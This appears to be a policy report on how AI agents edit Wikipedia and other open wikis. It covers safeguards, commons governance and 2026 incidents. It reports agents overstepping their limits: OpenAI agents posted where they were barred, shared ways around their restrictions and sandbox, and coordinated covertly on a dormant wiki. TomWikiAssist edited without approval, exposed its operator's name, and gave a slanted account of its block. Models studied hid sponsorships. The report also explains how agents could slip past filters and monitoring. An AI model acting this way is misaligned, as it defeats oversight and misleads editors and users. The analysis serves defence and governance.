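# Governing AI agents that edit Wikipedia and other open knowledge bases

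## Open knowledge bases, their safeguards and AI editors

An open knowledge base is a collection of information that almost anyone can read and edit. The best known is Wikipedia, an online encyclopedia that volunteers have been writing since 2001. It has more than 67 million articles across 300 languages, according to *Wikimedia Foundation*, a news report for The Record (Greig, 2026). Wikidata, a database of facts, and OpenStreetMap, a map of the world, work the same way. Each is a knowledge commons, a shared body of information that many people can use and add to under common rules.

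For most of Wikipedia's history, edits came from people or from simple programs that people had written for a single chore. AI agents are a new kind of contributor. Each is a program built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write and answer in ordinary language. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as researching a subject and saving edits, without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its goals. An operator with something to sell can have an agent write plausible encyclopedia text all day at little cost. Detecting that text depends largely on safeguards that volunteers designed for human contributors.

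### The path of an edit

Before English Wikipedia saves an edit, it checks the change against its edit filters, a stage that *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) describes in detail. Volunteers write these filters, which are short patterns. The "Shouting" filter, for example, matches when an editor without confirmed status adds a line of capital letters to an article. Depending on the filter's setting, the software may only log a matching edit, tag it for other editors to see, show its author a warning and a chance to revise, or refuse to save it. Some filters are based on speed alone and match when an account exceeds a set number of actions in a set time.

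In 2019 English Wikipedia had about 200 active edit filters and 154 volunteers with the right to change them. The software checks every edit against every active filter, which slows down saving, so the community caps the total number of conditions in the filters, and this limits how many filters can be active. Under its guidelines, filters should block an edit outright only if practically all good-faith editors would reject it. A polite, well-punctuated paragraph that presents a company as a market leader will usually pass the filters.

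With a few exceptions, Wikipedia publishes edits without prior review (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026, *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*). The main exceptions are protected pages, which administrators can close to new accounts or to everyone but themselves. The common form, semi-protection, requires only that an account be four days old and have made ten edits. After an edit, the page's public history shows the old and new versions, the time, the account name and any summary the editor wrote. Anyone can compare the two versions line by line, but the history doesn't show who controls the account or why they made the change.

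Within seconds, a program called ClueBot NG, which volunteers built and maintain, scores the edit for signs of vandalism and undoes it if the score is high enough. According to its Wikipedia user page, ClueBot NG catches roughly 40% of all vandalism. Patrollers, volunteers who watch the stream of recent changes, are the next layer. Many use tools such as Huggle, which lists suspicious edits and automates undoing them and warning their authors. Editors who have the article on their personal watchlist are slower to respond, and ordinary readers who happen to spot something odd are the last layer. The layers back each other up. Earlier research that Vaseva and Müller-Birn review found that when one layer is temporarily down, most malicious edits are still removed, but later. However, the fast layers look for crude damage. To catch the problem in our paragraph about the software company, a person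 has to open the cited source and see that it does not support the claim, and that check falls to the slower, manual layers.

Any editor who objects to a change can revert it, restoring an earlier version. If the author puts the text back, the two are supposed to discuss it on the article's talk page. If that fails, someone takes the matter to a noticeboard, a public page where editors report one type of problem. There are boards for vandalism, for conflicts of interest (outside relationships, such as employment or payment, that give an editor a stake in what an article says) and for sockpuppets (several accounts that one operator runs to deceive others). Administrators read these boards and can block an account. The German project reframetech describes a simple case. The bot ClueBot NG removed an angry outburst from an article on affordable housing, detected that this was the author's third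 offence and flagged the account, leaving the block to an administrator.

### Who does the work and who makes the rules

Administrators are ordinary volunteers with extra tools, according to Wikipedia's press kit, and have no editorial authority or job at the Wikimedia Foundation. English Wikipedia had 1,181 of them in March 2019 and 818 at a later count. A far smaller group of trusted volunteers, called CheckUsers, may compare technical data from different accounts. Wilmot (2026) recounts in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* that even co-founder Jimmy Wales has no special say over articles. When he objected to the neutrality of an article in November 2025, an editor told him to show his homework and argue his position.

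The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit in San Francisco, hosts Wikipedia. It raises money, controls the servers and develops the software, but does not edit content apart from occasional "office actions", according to Wikipedia's information page on the foundation. It also sets the terms of use, which bind everyone who edits. In 2024 the foundation counted more than 280,000 people editing its projects each month across all languages and sister sites, including people who fixed only one typo.

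The editor community makes the content rules, and three of them matter most for promotional editing. Neutrality requires an article to set out the significant views found in reliable sources, in proportion to their weight in those sources. In Wilmot's account, Wales gives the example that a peer-reviewed medical paper counts for more than a claim in a tabloid. Verifiability requires that readers be able to check a statement against a reliable published source. Notability requires that independent, reliable sources have covered a subject in some depth before it gets an article. A promoter has to get past all three rules, but can also use them as a guide to making text look compliant. When text has a flat tone and a footnote to a trade magazine, an editor has to read the magazine to see that the text breaks the rules.

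Other rules concern the contributor. Paid editors must disclose their employer and client, and volunteers must approve automated accounts before those accounts can edit. Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has also barred LLM-written article text, with narrow exceptions.

Not every open knowledge base has these safeguards. Wikidata, which the Foundation also hosts, stores short statements instead of prose, each made up of an item (such as a company), a property (such as its chief executive) and a value. Approved programs make a large share of its edits, so automated editing is normal there, and one false value can appear wherever other sites reuse it. OpenStreetMap has its own foundation and its own volunteers for serious disputes. Its main test is whether a thing exists on the ground, so a real shop may add itself, and promotion tends to involve invented or padded entries. Small independent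 wikis may have only one active administrator, or none. AI agents have already found some of these wikis. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described an abandoned German wiki, and Fortune (2026) described a high school teacher's chemistry wiki that received close to 30 agent edits between May and July. Smaller editions of Wikipedia can also be short of editors. One experienced editor told Song and colleagues that the Korean edition has about a tenth of the English edition's articles but only about 2.5% of its active contributors, or roughly four times as many articles per contributor.

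### How a commons survives

The standard account of why such arrangements last comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, pastures, irrigation systems and other shared resources that communities managed themselves, some of them for centuries. Many economists had expected shared resources to collapse, because each user gains by taking a little more while everyone bears the loss. Ostrom replied by distinguishing open access, where nobody can restrain anybody, from a governed commons, which has members who enforce its rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places this distinction at the root of the commons tradition.

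Elinor Ostrom identified eight design principles that durable commons tend to share and failed ones tend to lack. Clear boundaries define the resource, who may take from it and on what conditions. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) also includes contributing to the resource in its wording of this principle. The people affected by the rules help to make them. Monitors, who are users or answerable to users, watch both the resource and the people using it. Sanctions start mild and become harsher for repeated breaches. The remaining principles call for rules that fit local conditions, inexpensive ways to resolve conflicts, outside recognition of the community's right to organise, and nested layers of governance for large systems.

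Wikipedia is governed in many ways like a natural commons. Its editors write its rules and patrol its pages, and a vandal typically gets repeated warnings before a block. *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025) examines this comparison for Wikipedia and the preprint server arXiv, and finds that moderators are sometimes too few and that the analogy does not fully hold.

A knowledge base differs from a fishery because reading an article doesn't use it up, whereas a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. But text can be corrupted. Ostrom's framework can account for this, since *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) describes the framework's aim as a resource that is neither depleted nor degraded, although the paper also notes that the framework fits traditional commons better than digital ones. The scarce resource in a knowledge commons is the time of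 the people who check content. An hour that a volunteer spends on one doubtful paragraph is not available for any other, so reviewers' attention can be depleted like a fishery.

Volunteers on Korean Wikipedia built WikiVault, an LLM tool that mainly translates articles from English, and editors soon could not keep up with reviewing its output. Song and colleagues found that in the tool's first ten months, 55 editors, about 0.1% of those active, used it to create 11.1% of new articles and 27% of all added text. Editors organised extra checking, and the community eventually put limits on the tool. Its users were mostly experienced editors acting in good faith, and the software tagged each of their edits and reminded them to check the result. An operator who hid the automation and did not care about accuracy would create more work for reviewers with the same amount of text.

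Agents also make it harder to apply two of Ostrom's principles, clear boundaries and graduated sanctions. Wikipedia keeps its barriers to editing low because it wants strangers to contribute, and it has relied on the effort it takes a person to write a decent paragraph. Graduated sanctions depend on offenders minding the loss of their accounts. Someone who has built a reputation over years would mind, but an operator loses little if they can open another account and have an agent rebuild a modest editing record.

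### What the operator wanted

An agent that edits a wiki picks the page, the source and the wording itself. ClueBot NG, by contrast, does one task that volunteers have examined, and a person who asks a chatbot for a draft still decides whether to save it. Agents vary in how much of their choice they refer back to the operator, and this affects which safeguards could work.

Sometimes the operator is a company or its public relations firm, and it tells the agent to promote the company by improving the article about it or toning down a section on a lawsuit. People have long been paid to make such edits. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a London communications firm had paid an editor to make the pages of high-profile clients more favourable. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), the researcher Alberto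 Fittarelli explains that such edits tend to be small because hardly anyone notices small edits, which helps them lend a story credibility. An operator of this type has good reason to conceal its link to the article's subject, but the edits must favour somebody, so a patient reviewer can look for who benefits.

Another operator gives a loose instruction, perhaps to find and fill gaps in the encyclopedia, and lets the agent choose its edits. There is no client to find. The risks are errors, invented sources and the volume of edits, and the operator may not be watching closely enough to notice them. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wales said he would not let AI edit Wikipedia directly because "you can't really trust it enough", though he could see agents alerting editors to niche news. An operator who meant well will often stop when asked, if someone can identify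 them.

An agent may also use a wiki as a tool for an unrelated task. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Greig reports that some were attempts to turn a citation tool into a proxy for fetching data from other websites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that the edits did not reach pages that general readers see. In this case the operator probably never asked for an edit. Rules about neutrality or payment do little to address such behaviour, which the company running the agents is better placed to prevent than a patroller is.

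### Why the prize has grown

Wikipedia articles matter to promoters because people read them and, now, because AI systems use them. Developers have trained language software on Wikipedia's text for almost 25 years, as Stanford HAI's *Wikipedia in the Age of AI and Bots* (2026) notes, and chatbots with a search function look up articles while composing answers. An edit can therefore reach people who never open the article.

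In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real users' questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that the chatbots cited a fairly narrow set of sites repeatedly and a large number of others only rarely. Estimates of Wikipedia's share of chatbot citations differ by a factor of almost nine. The marketing firm Goodie ranked Wikipedia first, with 3.4% of 58.6 million citations between October 2025 and March 2026. Another vendor, Limy, found that Wikipedia received 0.39% of 7.6 billion citations. In Limy's data, Wikipedia's share fell from 1.46% to 0.22% over twelve months, mostly in a single drop between March and April 2026.

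Part of the gap may come from differences in the questions asked. Limy's data come from 977 client accounts, whose owners presumably care about products and brands, and chatbots often answer such questions by citing sources other than Wikipedia. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which followed 651 queries from June to September 2026, found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. Timing may explain some of the rest, since Goodie's count ended just before the drop that Limy recorded. The safest reading is that Wikipedia supplies between one citation in 30 and one in 260, and that its share may have shrunk during 2026. Even Limy's low figure amounts to about 29 million citations in its sample alone. Citation counts also leave out whatever a model learned in training and repeats without a link.

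Errors have also become harder to correct. A revert fixes the article immediately, but it does not correct answers that chatbots have already given or training data copied before the revert. Fewer people are likely to notice errors, too. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the Foundation reported that human page views fell by roughly 8% in 2025 and blamed generative AI and social media.

### When a safeguard scales

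Safeguards that work against a few dozen paid editors may fail against agents, mostly because agents' edits are cheap to produce and slow to check. If an agent produces a sourced paragraph for ten cents and a volunteer needs ten minutes to check it, a thousand paragraphs cost the operator $100 and take volunteers 167 hours to check. Reviewers also spend time on edits that turn out to be fine, so finding a bad edit takes longer than a single check. If one check takes *k* minutes and a share *p* of the checked edits is bad, finding each bad edit takes an average of *k*/*p* minutes. With ten-minute checks, that is 20 minutes when half the checked edits are bad and 200 minutes when one in twenty is. As agents' prose comes to resemble that of honest newcomers, *p* falls and reviewers spend more time per bad edit, even if the number of bad edits stays the same. A safeguard scales only if the defenders'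 effort per bad edit stays comparable to the operator's. It can achieve this by automating the check, covering many edits with one decision, or making each attempt more expensive for the operator.

Defences that take little effort to run can harm honest contributors, and any assessment of them should count that harm. The maintainers of ClueBot NG cap its false positive rate, the share of good edits it wrongly flags, at 0.1%. At this cap it catches about 40% of vandalism, compared with about 55% at the earlier cap of 0.25%. For every 100,000 good edits and 2,000 acts of vandalism, the looser cap catches about 300 more acts of vandalism but wrongly flags up to 150 more good edits, before later processing removes some of those mistakes. Wikipedia's volunteers chose the stricter cap. Newcomers whose first careful edit disappears within seconds may not make another, and losing them means fewer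 future reviewers.

A safeguard's effectiveness depends partly on whether it needs the operator's cooperation. WikiVault's edits were easy to trace because the tool tagged them, and disclosure rules and bot approval likewise depend on operators who come forward. These measures help manage willing operators but do little about an operator whose plan requires secrecy. Edit filters, patrols and blocks work without anyone's consent. Other measures need the help of an AI company but not of its customer. The Foundation asked for one in October 2026, when it said that AI companies' systems should at least be easy for non-profit website owners to identify. A company could do this for agents on its own servers, but not for a freely downloadable model that an operator runs on a private machine.

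## What AI agents have done on open wikis

Most of what is publicly known about AI agents on open wikis comes from four episodes in 2026. In March, English Wikipedia volunteers blocked two accounts, TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind. In September, independent researchers reported that agents had turned a nearly dormant German wiki, DseWiki, into a message board, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation published the results of a search for similar activity on its sites.

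### TomWikiAssist

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, said that Wikipedia was missing important material and that his AI agent, Tom, could probably do a decent job of adding it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). Tom ran on Claude, Anthropic's LLM, through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model take actions on its own. By the agent's account, Jacobs told it to edit Wikipedia, but Tom picked the articles and saved its changes without anyone's approval.

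The agent edited as TomWikiAssist and wrote mainly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent named three of its articles: Long Bets (a site for public wagers on the distant future), Constitutional AI (a method of training a model on written principles) and Scalable Oversight (ways to supervise AI on work that people struggle to check). The fullest account of the case, *TomWikiAssist* on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, describes the Long Bets article as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert's. The agent maintained that its edits were accurate and cited, but neither Gizmodo nor The Wikipedian reports that anyone checked the citations systematically.

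The size of its contribution is also unclear. Gizmodo writes of "a number of edits" and The Wikipedian gives no total. The agent wrote that it had been editing "at scale" and "for weeks", but the dates contradict at least the second claim. Both The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) put the account's first edits in the first week of March, and patrollers flagged its writing on 6 March, so it had been active for six days at most by then.

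Patrollers caught the agent, Tom, quickly because it was creating articles. Volunteers review every new article on English Wikipedia, and those who read Tom's recognised the prose as AI-generated. If Tom had added a sentence to an existing article, the edit would have appeared as one line in the list of recent changes, and no reviewer would have had to open it.

After the flag, the agent stated on its user page that an AI agent operated the account and that it took responsibility for checking its sources. An administrator then blocked the account indefinitely for running automation without bot approval. Editors also posted text meant to make Claude-based agents stop. The Wikipedian reports that this worked once, then failed after the operator changed the agent's code. Gizmodo reports only that it did not work, and may be referring to the second attempt.

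A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page. Less than a week after the block, the administrator used that page to ask what the agent was for. The agent answered at length a day later and gave the full name of the person it said was its operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity, a rule written on the assumption that a person does the revealing. Editors had to consider whether anyone was responsible for this disclosure and whether the name was correct. An LLM can invent a name, so a stranger might be blamed for the account.

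The agent then wrote what amounted to a formal complaint, under a heading that included the words "Conduct concerns". It cited Wikipedia's civility rule because an editor had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots. It described the trigger text as harassment and the questions about its operator as an attack on a private individual. The block prevented it from posting the complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing it. Administrators then took away its access to the talk page as well.

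The Wikipedian judged that the account caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. Most of the drama came after the block, and it took up volunteers' time. An agent can in seconds write a long complaint that cites the correct rule for each grievance, while editors have to read it and decide whether it has merit. An operator who wanted to keep a promotional paragraph in an article could use this ability to prolong a talk-page dispute until the other side gave up.

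When the agent could no longer use its talk page, it wrote about the block on its blog. In one post, "The Interrogation", it accepted the block as fair but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile, and left out the complaint it had filed. It also warned other agents about the trigger text on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Jacobs called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' efforts to identify him. Gizmodo notes that he also told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. This makes the blog posts weak evidence of what an agent does when left alone, since editors reading them couldn't tell which parts came from the model and which from Jacobs.

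### HermeneuticMind and the editors' debate

On 19 March, a day before English Wikipedia adopted its ban on LLM-written article text, editors reported a second suspected agent, an account named HermeneuticMind, on the administrators' noticeboard. According to The Wikipedian, the account was making LLM-generated edits across a range of articles through connections that hid its location. It disclosed nothing and ignored warnings. After the report, it went silent and an administrator blocked it. Nobody has established who ran the account or why, and The Wikipedian does not say how long it had been editing.

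Blocking a silent account, such as HermeneuticMind, reveals little about it. Editors learned which model TomWikiAssist used, what it was supposed to do and eventually who had sent it, but nearly all of this came from the agent or from Jacobs. With HermeneuticMind, they had only the edits and some technical traces. If the same operator had opened another account the next day, the block would not have helped anyone notice.

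In mid-February, before either account drew attention, editors opened a thread titled "AI agents are coming - what's the current state of protection?" on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's central discussion forum. By the time The Wikipedian wrote about it, more than 36 people had left over 140 comments. Some editors were calm, but one called the emerging capabilities an existential threat to the project, and another wrote that its destruction had already begun.

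Much of the argument was about whether Wikipedia needed new rules. Some editors pointed out that its existing rule against bot-like editing applies whatever technology produces the edits, so an unapproved agent already breaks it. Others replied that editors recognise bot-like editing mostly by its speed and volume, and that an agent can easily work at a person's pace. The TomWikiAssist case supports both views. The existing rule gave administrators sufficient grounds to block the account, but it did not help patrollers find the account, which they noticed because of its prose.

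A few editors suspected that TomWikiAssist was a person pretending to be an AI agent. Another replied that this made no practical difference, since editors would have to treat both the same way. That is right about the block, but the difference matters more when estimating how much editing to expect, because a person eventually gets tired. The same editor was willing to bet that anyone in the thread could build an agent to edit Wikipedia undetected. Nobody in the thread could settle the bet, because an agent that succeeded would leave no public sign of it.

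### DseWiki

DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI has not publicly explained why its agents went there. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, that the researchers who found the agents believe OpenAI had given them demanding research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. If so, OpenAI had no goal for the wiki. The agents wrote there to share answers and ways around the restrictions on their tasks.

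Published counts of the agents' edits range from 15,000 to 18,000. The first report, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, gave a minimum of 15,000 edits on DseWiki. ICT Business gives nearly 17,000 identified agent edits and about 18,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) also gives 18,000 messages, from agents using 3,700 names. Ars Technica and ICT Business both place all 18,000 posts on DseWiki, but the figure may include neighbouring wikis on the same host. tbreak (2026) reports that the agents first tried to edit a cluster of German-language wikis on 11 May. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected sites, including DseWiki.

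Whichever count is right, the volume was far beyond what the site was built to handle. Ars Technica reports that the activity lasted six weeks, so 17,000 edits is about 400 a day. But 18,000 posts under 3,700 names is only about five per name. If each name had been a separate Wikipedia account, a filter that limits how fast one account can edit might have caught very few of them. Semi-protection would have worked better because it requires ten earlier edits, and with an average of five, more than half of the accounts must have had fewer than ten. However, DseWiki would have had to protect every page, which would also have shut out human newcomers.

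The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May, according to tbreak. The wiki's moderator began deleting their pages in June, and the agents set up replacements as the pages disappeared. The moderator had evidently noticed the flood of pages within weeks, but nobody publicly connected them with OpenAI until 4 September, more than 14 weeks after the first edit. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) writes that the takeover went unnoticed for three months, but this is true only of who was behind it.

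The people who made that connection had no link to the wiki. A group that included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. The posts had appeared at superhuman speed and focused on the kind of technical questions AI companies use in tests. The posters called themselves and each other agents, and about half had chosen names that suggested a tie to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

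The names are weak evidence, since anyone can sign a post that way. The researchers found better evidence in the wiki's public server logs. ICT Business reports that about 98.5% of the agent edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses but that also has many other customers. OpenAI employees had also visited the site repeatedly. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own. The agents' motives are less certain. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* explains that the researchers had only what the agents wrote on the wiki. They lacked the agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts, which only OpenAI could supply.

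It is also unclear when OpenAI found out, and the company has not said what it knew or when. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that company officials had known for weeks before the report came out. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers found the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, and that they inferred employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, someone at the company probably knew by early summer, when the six weeks ended.

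OpenAI first responded on 4 September, saying it could not comment on a report it had not seen. It disputed an outside expert's description of the agents' tampering with the site as attempted hacking, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The next day it called the episode misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish a reporting framework. Nolan adds that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. A few days later, OpenAI told Reuters that a wider review had found nothing as severe as its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

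DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. Leitner told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him, and that the people and organisations behind the machine were responsible.

Others found more sites within hours of the researchers publishing their data. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere, according to Axios. Other investigators matched strings of text across sites or searched for the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these investigators found more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites in which agents worked together on an Iowa cancer task.

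The volunteer group that Wiedermann-Möller belongs to counted at least 14 sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify each claim, but everyone its reporters spoke to put the number above ten. Axios cautions that most of the finds were a handful of posts, often without independent confirmation, and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. Searching for matching strings takes little effort and covers many sites at once, as a safeguard against agents must. But it worked because the agents repeated themselves, and a promotional operator with different clients, pages and sources would leave fewer matches to find.

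### The Wikimedia Foundation's search

Reports like these prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to examine its own sites, focusing on agents that OpenAI operated. Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, published the findings on 5 October. None of the activity she described served a client or a point of view.

Almost all the edits the Foundation found were tests in sandboxes, pages where editors practise without affecting articles. A few were attempts to turn a citation tool into a proxy, which the Foundation called "potentially malicious". Agents also tried and failed to fetch data from other sites through Etherpad, a public note-taking tool the Foundation hosts. Other agents used Etherpad to keep notes about their tasks. Bot Mutiny quotes the Foundation as saying that it found no evidence of compromised systems or data, or of agents coordinating as they had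 on DseWiki. Nobody had asked for the community approval that automated accounts need.

The agents read far more than they wrote. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they made millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's public interfaces, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. Researchers and developers use this service to run complex queries on Wikidata. It partly failed in May, and Deckelmann said the agents' traffic may have contributed.

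OpenAI's agents may have added to the load on the service, but the evidence that they caused the outage is thin. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) compares the statement with the engineers' review of the outage, in which they blame "aggressive web scrapers", programs that copy data in bulk, and do not name OpenAI. The service was already fragile. It depends on a database program whose developers abandoned it in 2018, and scrapers had brought it down completely in January.

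The outage, which lasted nearly four days from 7 to 11 May, shows how hard it is to pick out one automated visitor among many. At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers gave answers from data that was more than 20 hours old. To decide whom to slow down, engineers examined a sample of one request in every 128, but the sample missed one of the scrapers. Someone found it on the last day by reading the logs by hand. In the meantime, the engineers' limits also affected legitimate users. During the January failure, an emergency block had shut out a person whose program made two requests an hour.

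Those engineers had complete logs from servers they controlled, and they were looking for an extremely active visitor. An agent that saves three edits a day creates almost no traffic, so this kind of monitoring would miss it.

The Foundation identified the agents through its own investigation and research by outside groups, including METR and Transluce, which study the behaviour of AI systems. It says only that it "believes" OpenAI operated them. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment, and the Foundation has not said whether the company ever notified it. If the agents contributed to the May outage, the Foundation publicly named them almost five months later.

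Deckelmann said she was concerned about the effort it had taken to investigate and attribute the activity. This work is expensive even for OpenAI, which has the best records. The company said it was reviewing 50 petabytes of data for unintended agent activity at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. Novaknown reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Volunteers who suspect an account on a small wiki don't have such records to search.

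The Foundation published a list of the edits, so anyone can examine them. It also warned that agents could make misleading edits in large numbers, which its volunteers and security staff would have to find and undo. Its investigation did not find this happening, but it focused on one company's agents and could not show whether other operators were already doing it.

### Which agents get caught

None of these cases is a proven promotional campaign. Jacobs said he wanted to fill gaps, OpenAI's agents were apparently working on tests, and HermeneuticMind's purpose remains unknown. But these cases don't show that promotional agents are rare, because the agents people noticed did things a promoter would avoid. TomWikiAssist created whole articles, which volunteers review one by one, and then argued with the reviewers. The agents on DseWiki posted hundreds of messages a day, many signed with OpenAI's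 name. Even HermeneuticMind, the least talkative of them, kept editing after receiving warnings.

Known cases can give a misleading picture of the agents editing a wiki if some agents are easier to catch than others. Suppose 100 conspicuous agents and 100 quiet ones are editing an encyclopedia, and volunteers catch 80 of the conspicuous agents but only five of the quiet ones. Conspicuous agents would then make up 94% of the 85 known cases, although they are only half of all the agents. The real catch rates are unknown. To measure them, someone would have to plant test edits or recheck a random sample of accepted ones, because a count of blocked accounts doesn't include the agents that volunteers missed.

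To show that an agent made a promotional edit, someone has to detect the agent and then connect its account with whoever gained from the edit. In 2026 the firmest connections came from the operators themselves. Jacobs spoke to a reporter, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents on DseWiki were its own. HermeneuticMind's operator did not come forward, and editors still do not know who it was. A company that hides its part in a favourable edit is also unlikely to come forward, so reviewers would have to look for signs of its interests in the text.

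## How an operator's goals shape what an AI agent writes

A company can get a more favorable Wikipedia article without asking its agent for advertising. Its goal can affect the text through the agent's standing instructions, the topics and sources the agent picks, the wording, and what the agent leaves out. The article can end up promotional even if a fair-minded editor would accept what the agent does at each of these points.

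### From instruction to edit

A payments company's communications department might run an agent with the instruction "Keep the article about us accurate, current and well sourced". Operators put standing instructions like this in the system prompt, which the model reads before every task and Wikipedia's editors never see. The agent may slant its edits without being told to, simply because it knows whom it works for. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, a study of financial prediction, found that when LLMs were told the purpose of their output, such as forecasting stock returns, their measures of sentiment and competition shifted towards that purpose, although the measures were meant to be independent of it. The study did not involve encyclopedias, but an agent that knows its client could similarly rate a critical news report as minor.

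The agent also decides what to edit. Norvane's agent would have plenty of legitimate updates to make, such as a new office, last year's revenue or an award. It might never open the section on customer complaints, because nothing there is out of date. Each edit would improve the article, and the page history has no entry for the edits the agent didn't make.

When the agent looks for sources, it will find many favourable ones, because companies publish a lot about themselves and trade magazines repeat much of it. LLMs also tend to adopt the slant of what they retrieve. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) tests how 19 influence techniques, drawn from research on communication and advertising, change how LLMs rank products. All seven models tested were susceptible to such framing.

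Paid content can also reach an agent through its tools. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed public servers in November 2026 that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside services. Of the 101,363 servers that answered, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, but only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads it collected were explicitly labeled as sponsored. An agent whose operator only wants to fill gaps in an encyclopedia could therefore pass on someone else's advertising, though on these figures that would be rare.

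An operator's goals can affect both how an agent words a fact and which facts it leaves out. "Norvane has 2 million customers" and "Norvane has grown to 2 million customers" could both be true, but the second sounds more like a success. Omissions are harder to catch, because a missing sentence gives a reviewer nothing to check. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) sorts commercial influence into tiers by how hard it is to observe. It treats framing as less visible than naming a product, partly because people cannot easily detect or contest an omission.

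Small biases multiply across an agent's editorial choices. Suppose the published record on a company contains equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable facts. The agent makes three choices (topic, source and what to leave out), and at each one a favourable fact is 1.5 times as likely to get through. The finished article then has about 3.4 favourable facts (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) for every unfavourable one, so 77% of its facts are favourable even before the agent's wording has any effect. A reviewer who examined any one of the choices would find only a modest preference, which the agent could justify.

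### Models told to favour a sponsor

Researchers have tested how far models go along with an operator's commercial interests, mostly by having them sell or recommend things. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, they suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritize airlines that sponsored the site. A customer then asked for help choosing between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

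Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about features such as price, duration or stopovers, but the models promoted the sponsor through tone and omission. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the requested one at least 93% of the time. On average, replies that mentioned a sponsored flight left out the price in 21% of cases and the sponsorship in 65%. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above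 the requested one, but it did not disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of the replies that mentioned the flight. This experiment is more worrying for an encyclopedia than the first, because an editor who checked each stated fact would have found nothing wrong.

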